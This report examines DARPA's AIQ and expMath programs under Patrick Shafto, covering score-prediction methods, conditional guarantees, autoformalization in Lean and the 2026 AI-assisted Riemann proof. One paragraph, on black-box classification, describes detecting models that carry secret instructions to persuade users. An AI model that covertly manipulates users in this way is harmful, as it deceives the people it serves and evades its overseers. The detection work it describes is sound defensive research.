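Shafto's argument for AIQ concerns what test scores can show about an AI system. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) credits him with the point that generalization is key. It then argues, without quoting him, that people give AI systems quizzes designed for humans, even though a system may answer differently when a question is reworded, and real tasks differ far more than that. DARPA's program page, *AIQ*, makes the same argument in nearly the same words. Shafto put it more strongly in the abstract of his 2026 ICML keynote, writing that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment."

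Quizzes work for people because examiners know something about how people learn. A student who can divide 846 by 6 can probably also divide 852 by 6. That inference is less safe for an AI system, which might have seen the first problem in training. Judging what an AI system can do from its answers is an example of the problem of induction, which Shafto studied in his early research.

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the program's solicitation, divides the problem into three levels.

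| Level | What researchers should be able to predict | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Specific problems | A model's results on questions close to those it has already answered | 1 |
| Classes of problems | Its results on a whole type of task, and on combinations of types | 1; combinations in 2 |
| Model architectures | Which design will do best on a class of problems, such as whether Llama or Phi-2 is better at logical reasoning | 2 |

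Each phase lasts 18 months. DARPA told bidders to budget from January 15, 2025, but in a July 2026 keynote Shafto reviewed progress "after one year." If work began around mid-2025, the first phase ends around the start of 2027. Some teams develop the mathematics and others test it on full-size models, and no organization may do both.

The solicitation suggests optimal transport, which Shafto's group had already connected to teaching, as one approach to architectures. One paper it cites applies the same alternating rescaling of rows and columns to the part of a language model that determines which words affect which others.

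### Predicting a score to within 5%

For specific problems, predictions "should be within 5% of the test value." DARPA does not say whether this means 5% of the score or five percentage points. If a model's true score on the unseen questions is 80%, the prediction must fall between 76% and 84% on the first reading, and between 75% and 85% on the second. The two readings differ more for hard tasks. For a true score of 10%, the ranges are 9.5–10.5% and 5–15%.

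This target needs no new theory if the unseen questions are of the same kind as the tested ones. Under ordinary sampling statistics, when the true score is 80%, a random sample of about 250 questions gives an estimate within five points 95% of the time, and about 385 questions give one within four points. To justify the program, AIQ's teams therefore have to either reach the target with far fewer questions or predict results on questions that differ from those in the sample.

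In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) worked on the first of these with AIQ funding. They turned each model's responses into lists of numbers that capture their meaning, then used these to place the models on a map where models with similar responses are close together. To predict a new model's score on a benchmark, they ask it a few questions, find its place on the map, and look up its neighbors' scores.

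Their theorem concerns the simplest version, which predicts that the new model will score the same as its nearest neighbor. With high probability,

prediction error ≤ γ × (δ + 2*c*),

where δ is the distance to that neighbor on the map, *c* is the largest error in placing any model, and γ is the most that scores can differ per unit of true distance. If γ is 10 points, δ is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, the prediction is off by at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 points. With enough other models and enough responses from each, δ and *c* become as small as one likes. The method then beats scoring the new model on the few questions alone, unless those few already give its exact score.

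The proof assumes that models close together on the map have similar scores, and that any new model is close to some already tested. Helm and colleagues tried the method on up to 95 language models, predicting each model's score without using others from its family. For these tests they fitted a linear formula to the map, which was more accurate than using the nearest neighbor. The table gives the average error in percentage points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

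| Questions asked | MedQA, scoring the answers | MedQA, using the map | MATH, scoring the answers | MATH, using the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9 | 11.7 | 35.3 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 9.7 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| 64 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

When there are few questions, the map is much more accurate than simply scoring the answers. With one MedQA question, though, it barely improves on guessing the average of the other models' scores, a guess that is off by 13.1 points. On MATH, simply scoring the answers is slightly better by 16 questions and clearly better by 64. The method saves money for people who test many similar models. It does not address Shafto's objection to quizzes, because it predicts the score on the rest of the same quiz. Helm and colleagues also note that a prediction from the nearest neighbor can never exceed the best score on record, which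 is a problem for the most advanced models.

A related theorem may be more useful for safety checks. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, used similar maps to detect hidden properties, such as whether a model was trained on sensitive data or has secret instructions to persuade users. In the simplest case, if a share ρ of questions reveals nothing about the property, the chance that *m* random questions all reveal nothing is ρ^*m*. If ρ is 80%, asking 14 questions reduces that chance to about 4%. The investigator also needs enough models already known to have or lack the property.

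### Guarantees and their assumptions

The main objection to AIQ is that any guarantee depends on which tasks a system encounters in use. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the general argument that safety guarantees are always relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning how often each kind comes up. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of algorithms that rely on machine-learned predictions, found a similar gap in practice. None of the work it covers proves, without further conditions, that a particular language model satisfies the assumption behind such a guarantee.

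A score of 80% can depend heavily on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose a model gets 90% of familiar questions right but only 40% of reworded ones, and that familiar questions make up four-fifths of the test. Its score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. If users reword half their questions, the score falls to 65%, far outside AIQ's target, even though the mathematics is correct. The prediction of 80% is accurate to within five points only if familiar questions make up between 70% and 90% of the total. A guarantee of at least 40% would hold for any mixture of the two, but few people would find it useful, and it would not cover a third kind of question.

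The objection is right that no theorem can guarantee performance on tasks about which it assumes nothing, but conditional guarantees can still be useful. A hospital that knew the 70% figure could monitor its staff's questions and stop relying on the prediction when the mix changed. This requires researchers to state their assumptions in a form others can check, and DARPA does ask teams in the AIQ solicitation to identify the key assumptions behind their predictions.

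Kitware, a software company that also works on ITM, is responsible for checking them. In *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the company announced a $3.7 million AIQ contract to build a toolkit called MAGNET. Researchers enter a theoretical claim and its conditions on an "evaluation card," and the toolkit tests the claim on real models and data. *MAGNET*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes the central question as whether guarantees hold in tests, given their assumptions. The toolkit was then a prototype. Kitware also plans to generate difficult problems unlike those in existing data, which bears directly on the objection. Such tests can expose a false claim, but passing them does not prove that a claim will hold for every future task.

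Shafto promised in his keynote abstract to highlight "promising avenues forward" toward combining theory with benchmarks. According to Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), he presented the company's work and recent efforts to use AI to translate the program's theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. His mathematics program, expMath, relies on the same kind of translation. For AIQ, a Lean proof would confirm that a guarantee follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold in use. Neither the abstract nor Kitware's account gives results against the 5% target.

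Shafto's public comments on AI safety are mostly about this kind of reliability. When DARPA launched AIQ, he said that progress in AI "raises the prospect of widespread integration with human partners in the military and society," and that the general aim was to find out "how to ensure AI systems will have the properties needed" for various problems. He does not appear to have taken a public position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or whether companies should slow its development.

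## The DARPA program on AI for pure mathematics

Shafto's third program, Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), pays researchers to build an AI co-author for pure mathematicians, who prove theorems without needing a practical use for them. When DARPA invited bids in spring 2025, AI systems still made mistakes on basic problems. In November 2026, eight months after the research began, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The program's goals and Shafto's forecasts predate that proof, so they can fairly be tested against it.

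### Two slow steps in mathematics

The program's solicitation, DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), gives two main reasons why mathematics advances slowly. Mathematicians usually prove a theorem using lemmas, smaller statements that together imply it, and finding useful lemmas takes experience and much trial and error. They then have to prove each lemma, and a proof that looks finished may have a gap. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap that took more than a year to repair.

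Mathematicians can take years to accept a correct proof. Thomas Hales announced a proof about the densest way to stack spheres in 1998, and it took over a decade for other mathematicians to be convinced it was right, according to *Strength in numbers* (2026), an article in The Economist. Shafto told the magazine that trust is the "core bottleneck in mathematics."

Writing a proof in Lean removes most of this doubt, because a computer checks every step. It also lets people solve the pieces of a problem separately and reassemble them, confident that each piece is correct, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026). The obstacle is translating proofs into Lean, which can take an expert anywhere from a day to several weeks for a single page, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*.

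expMath therefore sets its teams two tasks. One is to split a problem into lemmas automatically. The other is autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a language such as Lean, along with translation back again. DARPA justifies the program by pointing to hard problems that depend on mathematics, such as factoring large numbers, modeling the climate and building useful quantum computers. The program itself covers only pure mathematics, as DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) makes clear.

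### The missing-lemma test

DARPA suggests testing a system by removing a lemma from a paper and asking the system to supply it. The classic proof that √2 is not a fraction shows how this could work. Suppose √2 = *a*/*b*, in lowest terms. Then *a*² = 2*b*², so *a*² is even, and therefore *a* is even. Write *a* = 2*c*. Then *b*² = 2*c*², so *b* is even as well, which is impossible for a fraction in lowest terms.

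The argument twice uses the lemma that if the square of a whole number is even, so is the number. With that lemma missing, the system would have to:

1. propose it;
2. state it in Lean, for example as `theorem even_of_even_sq (a : ℕ) (h : Even (a ^ 2)) : Even a`;
3. prove it, for example by showing that an odd number 2*k* + 1 has the odd square 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1;
4. explain the proof in ordinary language.

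DARPA also accepts an equivalent lemma, such as "the square of an odd number is odd." Equivalence will be harder to judge for research papers. Evaluators can't use the strict logical meaning, because any two proved theorems imply each other. They also have to reject trivial answers, such as the whole theorem offered as its own lemma. A system might reproduce a lemma as well known as the one about odd squares from its training data, so DARPA requires the tests to include lemmas that were not in that data.

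The teams have 36 months to reach two targets, with an evaluation every six months. Their systems must correctly predict and prove lemmas in 90% of evaluation problems, and do so 100 times faster than a graduate student who repeats the solution by hand. If the student needs 50 hours, the system has 30 minutes. This speed target is stricter than one based on the original discovery, which may have taken years.

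The test material ranges from graduate textbooks to research papers. In its solicitation, DARPA asks for three fields in particular and names a famous problem in each: partial differential equations (Navier–Stokes), number theory (the Riemann hypothesis) and computational complexity (P versus NP). It does not require anyone to solve those problems.

These measures are a poor test of a co-author, because a system could meet both targets without ever helping a mathematician. DARPA told bidders that evaluations would focus on fully automated systems, that it was "not studying collaborative dynamics," and that human subjects were needed only to confirm that AI is faster.

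### The teams and the true start date

DARPA selected 13 university-based teams on March 21, 2026, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026). The UCLA team, led by computer scientist Wei Wang, has a three-year, $5 million contract. Its members include the mathematician and Fields Medalist Terence Tao. In a statement published by UCLA (2026), Tao said that translating proofs at scale "could potentially generate many new ways we can use the mathematical literature."

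A team from the University of Maryland and MIT has $2.6 million in DARPA funding. The team plans to train AI on how experts break problems down, including their failed attempts, which published papers usually leave out (Brachfeld, 2026, *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*).

Another award does cover collaboration. UC Irvine's *DARPA grant for AI to drive math breakthroughs* (2026) announced $2.6 million over three years to study how AI tools affect mathematicians' research. The mathematician Jesse Wolfson leads the project with colleagues at Irvine and the University of Southern California. According to the announcement, they will hold four-day workshops twice a year, where about 20 mathematicians will work in small teams and use AI on unsolved problems. Such work is closer to what a co-author would do than the missing-lemma test is, but progress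 on an unsolved problem is hard to measure. The announcement doesn't mention a comparison group working without AI, and without one it would be difficult to tell how much the tools had helped.

The kickoff meeting for DARPA's expMath program was almost certainly in March 2026, although the program page, DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics*, gives the date as March 2025. DARPA did not publish the solicitation until April 30, 2025 (*Math + AI = Tomorrow's breakthroughs*, 2025), and companies at the kickoff explained how their technology could help "expMath performers," of which there were none before 2026. In his slides for a February 2026 talk at the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute, Shafto still promised to announce the teams "imminently" (*Autoformalization and the future of math and science*). HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists a three-year expMath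 contract that began on March 18, 2026, after 43 bids, so the program should run until about March 2029.

### Shafto's forecasts

In April 2025, one of Shafto's slides for prospective bidders stated that o1, then one of OpenAI's reasoning models, "continues to abjectly fail at basic math despite claims of reasoning capabilities." Slashdot's *Could a 'Math Genius' AI Co-author Proofs Within Three Years?* quotes the slide from a report in The Register. In a video introducing the program, he said it was "very unclear that current AI systems can succeed at this task." He thought mathematicians were enthusiastic about changing how they work, though. That June, MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI and math* (2025) reported his complaint that they still did mathematics at chalkboards.

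The New York Times covered the program the same month, in an article that The Star reprinted as *Can AI quicken the pace of math discovery?* (2025). Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected to learn a lot about AI systems from how well people could get them to produce interesting material. He said mathematicians had "no intuition yet about which problems are going to be hard" for AI, in a passage that his university reproduced. Ellenberg had a stake in the program, since he was on a team applying for expMath money, but he turned out to be right to be uncertain.

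By February 2026 Shafto expected much faster progress. His Topos slides divide the history and future of AI mathematics into "ages."

| Age | Date on the slides | What the name refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | December 2021 | AI that suggests patterns for mathematicians to prove |
| IMO | January 2024 | The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students |
| Erdős | December 2025 | Open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős |
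| First Proof | February 2026 ("You are here") | A test on unpublished research questions |
| Fields Medal | "2026?" | Not defined |
| Millennium Prize | "2027-2028?" | Seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize |
| Science | "What is this?" | Not defined |

The slides list the last three entries separately from the names of the ages, and the table pairs them in order of appearance. First Proof was new that month. Its organizers released ten questions they had solved but not published, then made the answers public eight days later, according to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. In a second round that June, AI systems earned a pass on seven of ten problems, Johnson (2026) reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

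Shafto also listed four obstacles to autoformalization on a large scale:

- *Whether the formal statement means the same as the original.* Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so it will accept a proof that some number has a reciprocal of zero, although in ordinary mathematics none does. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, cites a project whose members discovered midway that a convention of this kind had changed their theorem. Shafto suggested comparing what follows from the formal statement with what follows from the original.
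- *The gaps that human authors leave.* In his example, a single theorem needed 39 definitions and lemmas, while the whole paper contained only 19. He proposed training AI to fill in more and more missing pieces.
- *Whether the proof really proves the statement.* A Lean file can compile, with a warning, even if its author has marked a step `sorry` and left it unproved.
- *Translation back into ordinary language.* A formal proof contains far more detail than a human reader wants.

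The same slides describe most AI mathematics so far as "hammer and chisel" work, with people as the bottleneck. They cite an essay on Alexander Grothendieck, who compared a hard problem to a nut and preferred to soak it in general theory until it opened easily. The solicitation reflects the same preference by calling for lemmas that mathematicians can reuse elsewhere. Shafto hoped that formalization would eventually spread to other sciences. He thought his original field, behavioral science, had the most to gain, although its limited theories made it poorly suited to formalization.

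In The Economist that April, he described the mathematical literature as "a hot mess of papers, text books and human heads," and said AI could organize it for younger mathematicians. He also warned that users still needed expertise, because "the AI makes mistakes, and you have to be able to figure out where." In May he, Tao and Maryna Viazovska, another Fields medalist, were guests on the magazine's podcast. The summary of the episode, *Maths enters its AI era*, mentions the same hope, that AI could put the literature into a common language and reveal connections between distant fields, but does not attribute it to any one guest.

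### The three named problems in late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line and gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge announced the proof on November 20, 2026, as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the code proves the hypothesis, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

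The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth flow of fluid in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists it, both with and without an outside force on the fluid, among the problems mathematicians have resolved with substantial help from AI. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. It appears to still be open, and Brune and van Erven do not include it among their examples.

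If "2027-2028?" belongs to the Millennium Prize age, Shafto was slightly too cautious. The Riemann proof came six weeks before 2027 began, and Navier–Stokes is also a Millennium problem. Still, the forecast was good for one made in February 2026, and far closer than his doubts of the previous April would have suggested.

The proof also shows which of his four obstacles remain. It proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so nobody has to rely on Alpöge or Claude to translate it into Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden gap. A second, independently written checker accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million declarations (definitions and proved statements) that the theorems depend on.

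Translation back into ordinary language is unfinished. Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but it reduces the hypothesis to 13 further statements that it does not prove. Claude and Alpöge have completed the first three steps of the missing-lemma test on an enormous scale, but not the fourth.

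AI companies have also made progress in formalizing existing proofs. The startup Math, Inc. took only weeks to put Viazovska's results on sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions into Lean. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic has produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the solicitation's example of how easily a proof can have a gap.

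### Whether language models were enough

In the solicitation, DARPA claimed that advances in AI for mathematics would have to "go beyond statistical approaches in current language models." It also accused the technology industry of avoiding the problem of abstraction, which is how to find ideas that apply beyond a single case. Results in theorem proving have mostly contradicted the first claim. Nature reported in May 2026 that many of the recent advances came from general-purpose language models without special mathematical training.

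DARPA could reply that the models of 2026 differ from those of 2025 and had human guidance. Proof checkers give developers nearly unlimited automatic feedback for training, as Collas notes, so a model can learn from whether its proofs work as well as from human writing. Alpöge guided Claude for months, but guidance was not always necessary. Torres cites a Quanta report that OpenAI obtained most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt each. None of this is the new approach to abstraction that DARPA considered essential in its solicitation.

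The claim is better supported if it is about finding new ideas. Nature found that the models had mostly reused known techniques. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist at Cambridge, told The Economist in April that the models had trouble applying what they had learned from one problem to another. In August Collas wrote that no system yet chose which definitions were worth making. The Riemann proof may contain new ideas, but mathematicians will not know until they have worked through it.

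The solicitation's claim that "improved understanding, not mere technical correctness, drives mathematics forward" was easier to defend. Tao and 24 other Fields medalists made a similar argument on September 11, 2026, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Tao was also on an expMath team, so he evidently did not object to all work on AI mathematicians.

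Their criticism nevertheless applies in part to expMath, whose two numerical targets measure lemmas proved and time saved. The requirement to explain each proof in ordinary language comes closer to testing understanding, but a system could write a correct explanation that nobody learns from. A better test would be whether mathematicians who read the explanation could use the lemma on another problem.

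Shafto does not appear to have commented publicly on the declaration or the Riemann proof. His latest known contribution to the debate, from August 2026, was checking the passages about expMath in Collas's essay, for which Collas thanks him. Collas argues that theorems are only the residue of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding. Shafto is therefore a source for the essay's description of the program, but the acknowledgment does not show that he agrees with its argument.
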